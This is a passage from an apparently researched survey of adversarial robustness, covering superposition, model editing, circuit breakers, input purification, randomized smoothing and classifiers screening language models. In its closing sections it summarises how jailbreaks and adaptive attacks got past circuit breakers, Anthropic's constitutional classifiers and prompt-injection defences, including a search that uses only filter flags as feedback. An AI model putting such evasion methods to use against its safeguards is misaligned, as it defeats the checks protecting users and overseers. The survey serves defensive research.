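Gorton and Lewis tested the theory in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, published in August 2025. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover all 100:

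x′ = ReLU( WᵀW x + b )

*W* is the table of weights that compresses the features, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between them. *b* is the learned threshold, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The rarer the features are in the data, the more of them the model stores. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from 100% to 10% of the time, then attacked each model by changing its inputs by a tenth of a typical input's length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the model arranged its features in opposite pairs.

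Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models became less vulnerable and also represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had twice the average interference of the robust one. Robust models were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

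Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier instead. Each input contains some evidence for every class, and the classifier has to pick the class with the most. They varied how many classes had to share each internal dimension, and measured robust accuracy in percent:

| Internal dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
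|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no change to an input that fooled the model without also changing the right answer. With superposition, PGD found nearly the same changes that Stevinson and colleagues had calculated from the overlaps alone. Attacks transferred between models 5% of the time when the models had arranged their features arbitrarily, and 98% of the time when the data forced them into the same arrangement. A shared arrangement of features is therefore a second possible reason why attacks transfer, besides separate networks learning the same faint patterns.

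A third toy study, *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), found that features that each had their own direction were more robust to noisy inputs and labels than features that mixed several concepts. Random noise is a much easier test than an attack, so this result adds only a little evidence.

### Does it hold in real classifiers?

Nobody can read the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of features and reconstruct a layer's activity using only a few of them at a time. The more features a layer has packed together, the harder accurate reconstruction should be. Gorton and Lewis compared a conventionally trained ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with three versions trained against attacks of increasing size. Using the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks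 more accurately.

They also counted the active features. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351, as one would expect if attacks work by pushing on many features at once. But the one-step attack, which also tends to fool undefended networks, raised the count only to 128.

Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, and the result has another possible explanation. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, which leaves it with less to represent. Its activity would then be easier to reconstruct, and the network would be more robust, even if superposition had caused none of the original mistakes. Settling this would require adjusting superposition in a real network and seeing whether robustness changes, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they don't know how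 to do.

Stevinson and colleagues came closest, though only for one layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final decision, and varied its width from two dimensions to ten. With two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted well which other classes' scores an attack would disturb (a correlation of 0.89), but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten. Overlap therefore shapes attacks on real classifiers when a layer is narrow enough.

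Widening the layer cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from about 58% to 89%, but it hardly changed robustness. Accuracy under PGD, at a quarter of the usual budget, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attack caused the network with the least overlap to misclassify about 85% of the images it normally got right, compared with 80% for the network with the most overlap.

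Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply a result of low capacity. The figures also count against trying to fix a classifier by separating its features, since removing most of the overlap in the last layer left the network almost as easy to attack. Overlap in earlier layers may still be to blame, because the experiment did not control it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and accept that other causes may matter more in some networks.

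### What separating the features would cost

Gorton and Lewis infer that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network must give up some capacity to become robust, because superposition lets it do the work of a much larger network. *Toy Models of Superposition* made a similar prediction in 2022, that robust models would perform worse because they represent fewer features. Robust classifiers do have lower clean accuracy and benefit from extra size, but several other theories predict the same.

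This is discouraging for editing, because the overlaps would be part of how the network stores what it has learned, and there would be no faulty component to remove. An editor could delete features, which reduces accuracy, or add dimensions, which makes the network larger. Rearranging the overlaps so that they do less damage might have smaller drawbacks. The toy models that were more robust than expected suggest that some arrangements are safer than others, but adversarial training produced those arrangements.

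### Rewriting a single rule

Other researchers have started from a known failure instead of a general theory. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) describes a way to change how a trained classifier treats one concept, with almost no new data. The method can be used to adapt a classifier to new surroundings or make it ignore misleading clues. For example, it might be used to help a classifier that recognises cars on roads recognise them on snow too.

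The method treats a layer as a table of weights *W* that turns an input pattern *k* into an output pattern *Wk*. Suppose *k*\* is the pattern for snow and *v*\* is the output the layer normally gives for a road. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W + ( v\* − W k\* ) k\*ᵀ / ( k\*ᵀ k\* )

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the rest of the network now receives "road" whenever there is snow. A pattern at right angles to k\* gives the same output as before. If a pattern of the same length overlaps with k\* by 0.1, its output shifts by a tenth as much as the output for snow. Practical versions also account for which patterns are common, to limit the damage to ordinary inputs.

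Superposition makes editing harder too, because the overlaps that an attacker can exploit also spread an edit's side effects. A more basic limitation is that researchers have to discover a failure before they can rewrite the rule behind it, so the edit does not stop an attacker who finds a different failure.

### Switching off the parts that respond to text

The best-tested edits of this kind protect CLIP against typographic attacks, which add a misleading word to a picture. For example, CLIP labels a picture of a cat as a goose when "Goose" is written across it. A person would still see a cat, but there is no limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel.

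CLIP's image network cuts a picture into patches and uses units called attention heads to pass information between them. Some heads also pass information to a running summary of the whole picture, which CLIP uses to classify it. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry written words into this summary. They printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on it. They then switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on attacked pictures, and stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point.

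The final edit switched off at most 10.1% of the heads and involved no training. Across five sizes of CLIP, it raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with a wrong label printed on them by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the clean versions changed by less than one point. The largest drop in accuracy on any set of normal pictures was 1.74 points, on aircraft. To test whether these heads caused the errors, Hufe and colleagues varied the heads' attention to the picture. Attacks worked better as that attention increased and worse as it decreased.

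They also edited a CLIP model that detects skin cancer. Adding text to photographs of skin lesions had lowered the model's accuracy by up to 22%, and the edit raised accuracy under this attack by up to 19.3%.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues found a way to choose the heads without labeled pictures. They trained a separate sparse dictionary, much like a sparse autoencoder, on each head's output and looked at which photographs activated each feature. Photographs that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, while those that activate a feature for text, such as bottles, book covers and street signs, have only writing in common. The heads to switch off are those dominated by text features.

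Another variant, also tested, switches off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across five sizes of CLIP. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the image network unchanged and trains an extra piece of text to go with the class names.

| Method | Clean ImageNet pictures | Mixed text attacks | Objects with sticky notes | Computer-edited scenes |
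|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always off | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, heads off when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The conditional version protects somewhat less but loses almost no accuracy on clean pictures. For the largest CLIP model, it reduced that loss from about three points to 0.4. The sticky-note result comes from only 171 pictures, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, but it appears on all the collections.

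These edits worked because the weakness was concentrated in a few parts of the model, though those parts weren't perfectly separate. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled symbols, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same, so the heads respond to how writing looks, not to what it means. In the smallest model, they also responded to plain borders.

All the tests in the table use fixed pictures that nobody had optimised against the edited model. Hufe and colleagues say that an adaptive attack isn't feasible because an attacker can't adjust words by following a gradient, but attackers can search without gradients. They could try thousands of words, fonts and positions on the edited model and keep whatever works. They could also attack the conditional version with text that keeps a head just below its threshold, which would leave the head switched on.

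The edits also protect only CLIP's summary of the image. LLaVA and similar systems use the individual patches too, so text in the image can still reach them. There is also no reason to expect these edits to stop PGD, which can fool CLIP without any text.

### Does pruning make a network robust?

Pruning is a blunter edit that deletes weights by setting them to zero. Researchers usually prune a network to make it smaller, but pruning could also improve robustness if the weakness depended on weights the network doesn't need.

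Most researchers study the more modest question of whether a robust network can stay robust as it shrinks. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for making small, robust networks. Twenty-five of them use adversarial training at some stage. One, called RST, never trains the weights and uses adversarial training only to choose which of them to keep. In these methods, the robustness comes mainly from training against attacks, and pruning is meant to preserve it.

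In a small example from *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) deleted the smallest 20% to 80% of the weights in an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, then retrained the rest. Accuracy under PGD was 91.2% before pruning and between 89.6% and 92.3% afterwards, which is within the normal variation between runs. Deleting the small weights neither removed the remaining weakness nor made it much worse.

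Dangarikar and Merkel cite one earlier study in which pruning gave results competitive with adversarial training, without using it, but another in which heavy pruning made networks easier to attack. The first claim would need support from strong adaptive tests, which many other defences have failed. Removing weights may also be riskier in adversarially trained networks. When Dangarikar and Merkel zeroed weights at random, without retraining, these networks lost clean accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, although the results varied widely between runs.

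### Rerouting a language model's harmful answers

For language models, the best-known edit is the "circuit breaker", which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced as a defense against jailbreaks in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their reasoning is a good general argument for working on a model's internals. Countless prompts might get a model to explain how to make a weapon, but the explanations have a lot in common. If the model's internal activity while giving such an answer is similar whatever the prompt, a designer can disrupt that activity without anticipating the attack.

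The method, called representation rerouting, compares the model being edited with a frozen copy of the original. It uses one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations, and minimises

L = c₁ · max( 0, cos(h₀, h) ) + c₂ · ‖ g₀ − g ‖

Here *h* is the edited model's internal activity on a harmful answer and *g* is its activity on an ordinary conversation, while h₀ and g₀ are the original model's activity on the same texts. The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term pushes the activity on harmful answers away from its original direction until the two are at right angles, and the second keeps the activity on ordinary conversations close to the original. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. An edited model that begins a harmful answer tends to break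 off into nonsense or a refusal.

A low-rank edit changes only small tables of weights added to the model. For an original table of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million weights, the edit might need about 131,000 new ones, or under 1% as many.

Zou and colleagues tested the edit on two open models, Mistral with 7 billion weights and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The first four rows give attack success rates in percent, and the last gives a score out of ten for normal conversation:

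| | Mistral, ordinary safety training | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, rerouted | Llama 3, ordinary safety training | Llama 3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Gradient attack on the prompt | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attacker alters the tokens' numerical codes | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
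| Conversation score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The third row shows the advantage of working on the model's internals. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, so an attacker who can write the opening words gets past it. Rerouting still applies after the model has begun a harmful answer. Adversarial training did better than rerouting against the gradient attack, which was used in that training, and slightly better against requests translated into other languages. The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training in general, since the adversarially trained model used one early version of the method and had less conversational training.

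Later tests were much less favourable. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the success rate of the attack on the tokens' numerical codes to 100% with a few simple changes. This attack requires full access to the model, because the altered codes don't correspond to real words. Zou and colleagues had called this threat model unrealistically strong, and Schwinn agrees that the result may not carry over to ordinary prompts. But when Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences in 2025, attacks written in ordinary text also broke circuit breakers.

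This is probably because the central assumption holds only in part. Rerouting changes the activity that harmful answers in the training set produced in the original model. An attacker who optimises against the edited model can look for other activity that leads to the same information. The edit made many standard attacks fail, which is useful if the aim is to make attacks harder, but it did not remove the model's ability to give harmful answers.

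### Is there a place to cut?

People who doubt that editing can replace training point out that successful edits have mostly fixed failures that somebody could name, such as misreading a label. Small pixel changes may instead exploit many small weaknesses at once. In the example with 80 overlapping features, removing one overlap would reduce the attacker's shift from 0.4 to 0.395, and halving the shift would require removing 40. If a real classifier's weakness is similarly spread across many layers, an edit large enough to remove it would amount to retraining the network.

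The edits with the broadest effects also depend heavily on training. Circuit breakers use ordinary gradient descent, but on harmful answers instead of attacks. The edited network that holds the CIFAR-10 record gets nearly all its robustness from earlier adversarial training. This suggests that editing currently works better as a final step after training than as a substitute for it.

Supporters can fairly reply that the tools are new. Researchers have worked on attacks and defences for two decades but have studied superposition for only a few years, and they still can't measure it directly in a real network. Defences against typographic attacks have improved quickly. Within about 15 months of *Dyslexify*, Liu and colleagues had found a better way to choose the heads and had nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean images. If someone learns to control superposition in a large classifier,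 researchers will be able to test the theory properly for the first time, and they may get an editing method that doesn't require naming each failure in advance.

Narrow repairs are also easier to check than general robustness. It is very hard to confirm by testing that a classifier resists every change within a budget. To check that certain heads no longer carry text into CLIP's summary, a researcher can measure what those heads contribute and then try new words, fonts and positions. A clinic whose skin-cancer detector never needs to read loses nothing useful by removing that ability, so the repair could be worth having even if PGD attacks still succeed every time.

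## Can inputs be cleaned or screened outside the model?

Many people who rely on a model can't retrain or edit it. The model may belong to another company, or its training may have cost too much to repeat. They can still use external processing, which doesn't change the weights. One component can protect several models, and its owner can replace it without changing any of them. Most image purifiers are trained only on ordinary pictures, so nobody has to list the attacks they should stop.

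Cleaning or screening images has a poor record. Attackers have beaten most purifiers by treating the purifier and classifier as one network and following the gradient through both. One method based on random noise is provably robust, but only to small changes in the input. Defenses outside the model are more promising for language models, partly because attackers usually see less of the system, and partly because designers can limit what an AI agent can do, regardless of what it reads.

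### From JPEG files to generative models

Early defenses blurred pictures, compressed them as JPEG files or resized them at random to try to remove the attacker's change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different cleaning methods change unattacked pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, so an attacker can get around these defenses by computing the gradient as if the filter had done nothing.

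Later defenses rebuilt each picture with a generative model. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists several, including Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. These defenses did little better once attackers took the cleaning step into account. In a comparison in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), PixelDefend had 9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a method that hid parts of the picture and reconstructed them had 15%.

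### How diffusion purification works

Nie and colleagues proposed a stronger purifier, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise from pictures. An image generator starts from pure noise. DiffPure starts from the picture it has received and goes only part of the way towards noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here *x* is the picture, *z* is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as noise is added. At the setting Nie and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. The picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise typically shifts each value by about 40 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker can shift it by at most 8.

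The network then removes the noise in many short steps. At each step it estimates the noise, subtracts a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. But noise hides the features that distinguish a horse from a dog. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

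On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% accuracy on clean images at the setting that best balanced the two. The best network of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41% and 44%, depending on the classifier.

DiffPure also did well against a different kind of attack, which is the strongest argument for purification. When the attacker slightly warped the picture instead of recolouring its pixels, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against per-pixel attacks kept 4.8%. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use and couldn't correct changes in colour.

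In hindsight, one experiment in the paper gave reason to doubt DiffPure's measured robustness. Nie and colleagues tested a version that removed the noise without adding any more at each step. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%. Much of DiffPure's measured robustness therefore depended on randomness, which can make a classifier harder to fool but can also just make the attack's gradients less useful.

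### Why DiffPure's score fell

An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step to attack DiffPure properly, but storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by solving a second equation backwards, which gives the right gradient in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps so that they could compute the gradient directly, and averaged it over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, and that of a related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Lee and Kim also found that plain PGD worked much better than AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had relied on. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60%.

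Later researchers computed the full gradient with a method called checkpointing, which saves the picture at each step, discards the rest of the calculation, and recomputes one step at a time while working backward. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes even in these attacks. Some averaged over too few random draws. In others, a rounding error made the backward calculation use slightly different time settings from the forward one. For purifiers that use the original picture to guide the denoising, the software left out part of the gradient.

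One such purifier, MimicDiffusion, builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported over 92% robust accuracy. It scored less than 28% once the missing gradient was restored, even when Kassis and colleagues purified each picture 128 times and took a majority vote.

Most researchers had also purified each attacked picture only once before checking the label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that this understates the risk if an attacker can submit the same picture again. If each purification has a 10% chance of producing the wrong label, a single test will usually give the correct label, but the chance of ten correct labels in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

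The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in successive tests. The classifiers behind the purifier varied in size, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Test | How the researchers scored each picture | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.05% |
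| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All ten purifications had to succeed | 17.19% |

Most of the drop on the single-purification test had happened by 2023. The later fall to 17.19% reflects both a stricter standard and better gradients. On the same ten-purification test, an earlier attack with faulty gradients had only brought the figure down to 36.91%. The fair standard depends on the system, since a login page can lock an account after a few failures, but a spam filter usually lets the sender try again. A majority vote gives the defender some protection but requires ten times the computation.

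Kassis and colleagues argue that these attacks succeed because they target the purifier itself. A purifier is meant to return any picture to the range of natural ones, but it relies on a neural network that makes its own mistakes. An attacker can follow the gradient through that network to steer its output towards a picture that the classifier will get wrong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offers some separate support, reporting that purifiers more often smooth or redirect the attacker's change than restore the original picture.

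A different attack did even more damage by spreading smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which noise hides less well than separate changes to each pixel. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because this attack had no per-pixel budget, only a limit on a computed measure of visual similarity. Placing an adversarially trained network behind the purifier did not help either, leaving accuracy at 0.78%.

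### Where purification stands in 2026

Exact gradients are now practical to compute. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack as 45.69% with one purification and 42.75% when they averaged its predictions over 50 purifications. A purifier based on an older type of diffusion model scored 35.29% with the same averaging. A third purifier, which repeatedly adjusts a picture to make it more typical of the training data, scored 6.08%. Hill helped develop that approach in 2021, when a version of it kept about 55% accuracy under a weaker attack.

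DiffPure's accuracy under attack has therefore stayed a little above 40% through three years of improving attacks, provided the attacker is not allowed to exploit unlucky random draws. That is far better than the 0% of an undefended network, but well below the 74% that adversarial training alone has reached.

Newer purifiers report much higher scores. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, adjust each picture over many steps instead of adding noise and removing it once. At each step they make two estimates of the clean picture. One comes from adding heavy noise and removing it, which destroys most of the attacker's change but also fine detail. The other comes from light noise, which preserves more of both. They then move the picture towards

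target = heavy + γ · (light − heavy)

When γ is 1, the target is the light-noise estimate. The method worked best against per-pixel attacks when γ was 1.5, which exaggerates the detail that heavy noise had removed.

The purification method TARO scored 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any adversarially trained network, but against an attack that only approximated the gradient through the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the whole process, on 128 images, the score was 71.09%. A version that added a model of what attacks look like scored 87.50% on the same test. However, training that extra model requires generating attacks, and avoiding that step is one of purification's main attractions.

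Another reason for caution is that one version of TARO lost only about half a percentage point under a third kind of attack, falling from 93.59% to 93.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even people do worse than that, so the attack probably missed the most harmful changes. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks which skip part of the gradient can make purifiers like theirs look far more robust than they are. TARO also withstood the smooth attack that had reduced DiffPure to zero in their tests, though they used only 64 pictures. These results are promising, but similar ones have often failed when outsiders repeated the test.

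The latest work, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), applies purification to AI agents that read web pages as pictures. It attacks two purifiers with exact gradients through every denoising step. Running the attack for longer on 20 web-shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points and the other's by 2.5. A budget of 128/255 lets an attacker turn any page plain grey, so a strong enough attack should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy at that budget, but the check used only ten pages, so it's hard to say whether the attack had reduced accuracy to that level.

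### Looking at several resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence inspired by the human eye, which makes constant tiny movements and so never judges from a single still image. The method makes versions of a CIFAR-10 picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour, then enlarges the versions to the same size and stacks them. The classifier learns to label the whole stack, so the defence is not purely external processing, but it needs no adversarial training.

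It also takes predictions from the network's internal layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the earlier layers' predictions at "dog". If the layers' scores were averaged, one layer with a large error could determine the result. Suppose four layers score "dog" 2 points above "car", and a fifth scores "car" 20 points above "dog". The average favours "car" by 2.4 points, but the median favours "dog" by 2. Their rule, CrossMax, first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes the median or another high-ranking score.

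Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, beating the records of the time. Attacks on the network also produced images that people could recognise as the target class, and they proposed that a model with this property will be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' public code. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. They then computed the attack on a copy that averaged the layers instead of using CrossMax, and accuracy fell to 32.6% when they tested the resulting images on the real defence. Averaging over the random shifts lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps and a different loss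 lowered it to 11.3%. Both CrossMax and the randomness had been obscuring useful gradients. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%.

The first version of this re-test was wrong because it measured each attack round's change from the end of the previous round instead of from the original picture. Over as many as 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected it. With the proper limit, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence. The two sides' figures now differ by a few points, and both are far below the original 48%.

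Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. In a lecture, he showed attacked pictures of a house and a sea, which the network classified as a road and a mountain. Given a short list of labels, most of the audience chose the same ones as the network. Two pictures are not much evidence, but his argument fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that some attacks within the usual size limit change what people see. Zhang and colleagues saw recognisable changes in some of their own attacked pictures but not in others, and concluded that attacks that look meaningful to people are not a reliable sign of robustness.

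### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on anybody finding the best attack. It classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and gives the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than *R* can alter the answer:

R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

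*R* is the limit on the overall length, or L2 norm, of the change. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The most common label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the runner-up has at most 0.01, and the radius is

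0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

To prove the result, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that still labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. Its boundary is flat and lies directly in the attacker's path, 2.33 standard deviations away. Changing the picture by a length of 1.0 moves the noisy copies two standard deviations closer to the boundary, and 63% of them still get the right label. At a length of 1.16, the share falls to half. Any other classifier that fits the measured probabilities does at least as well.

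Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a defence labels correctly with a proven radius of at least a given size, is a lower bound. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. The second column shows how much each value changes when a change of the given length is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a picture.

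| Length of change | Same change per pixel value | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12% | 44% |

Changing each of *n* values by ε produces a total change of length ε√*n*. On CIFAR-10, where √*n* is about 55, the radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees safety against changes of about 5/255 per value. On an ImageNet-sized picture, where √*n* is about 388, it guarantees safety only up to 0.8/255, which is less than one brightness level. The usual budgets are larger, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

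The same proof can look strong or weak depending on the threat model. A guarantee for changes of length up to 1.0 covers an attacker who changes one pixel value completely or a thousand values by 8 levels each, but it covers very little if the attacker may change every value at once. Larger pictures can also tolerate more noise, because blurring removes much of it, so a designer can recover some of the lost protection by raising σ. A picture without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the classifier may be much more robust than the worst one that fits the measurements.

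Sampling also limits the provable radius. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly, so the defence estimates it from noisy copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, this only shows that p₁ is at least about 99.93%. With noise of 0.5, the largest provable radius is then 1.6, less than the 1.74 needed to cover 8/255 on CIFAR-10. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* eases this trade-off by choosing the amount of noise separately for each picture.

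Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a ready-made diffusion denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier. Without retraining either, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations of length up to 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which deals with the mismatch between denoised and normal pictures, reports 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5.

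These systems use nearly the same parts as DiffPure. Both add noise and remove it with a diffusion model, but smoothing also takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies and measures the margin, which makes the proof possible. Kassis and colleagues object that so many runs per picture are impractical and that attackers can make invisible changes too large for the certificate to cover. Both objections are fair for a camera in a car, but they matter less where a wrong answer is serious and there are a few minutes to compute each one.

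### Screening what a language model reads and writes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-documented filter for language models. The filter was built to stop people from getting detailed help with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons.

The researchers wrote rules for what is allowed and forbidden, then had language models generate thousands of examples of each, including translations and known jailbreak styles. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second checks each answer as the model writes it, so the system can cut off the answer partway through.

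Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most dangerous questions.

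Anthropic's 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluates each answer together with the preceding conversation, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer in harmless-looking words. A lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Part of the screening uses the protected model's internal activity, so the distinction between external processing and work on a model's internals is becoming less clear. Over 1,700 hours of human testing found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

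Automated attacks have since done better against the earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute described *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a search whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. It found universal jailbreaks against the system. The search also triggered a great many flags, so a company that watches for suspicious accounts as well as suspicious messages has a good chance of noticing it.

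Filters have done worse against prompt injection. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues later found much the same in a study of 12 defences. Injected instructions are harder to detect because their danger can depend on who wrote them, which the text alone doesn't show. Instructions for making a nerve agent look dangerous wherever they appear, but "Forward this to the accounts department" is dangerous only if the wrong person wrote it.

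### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website form that expects a name. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it reads everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. The agency therefore advised designers to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

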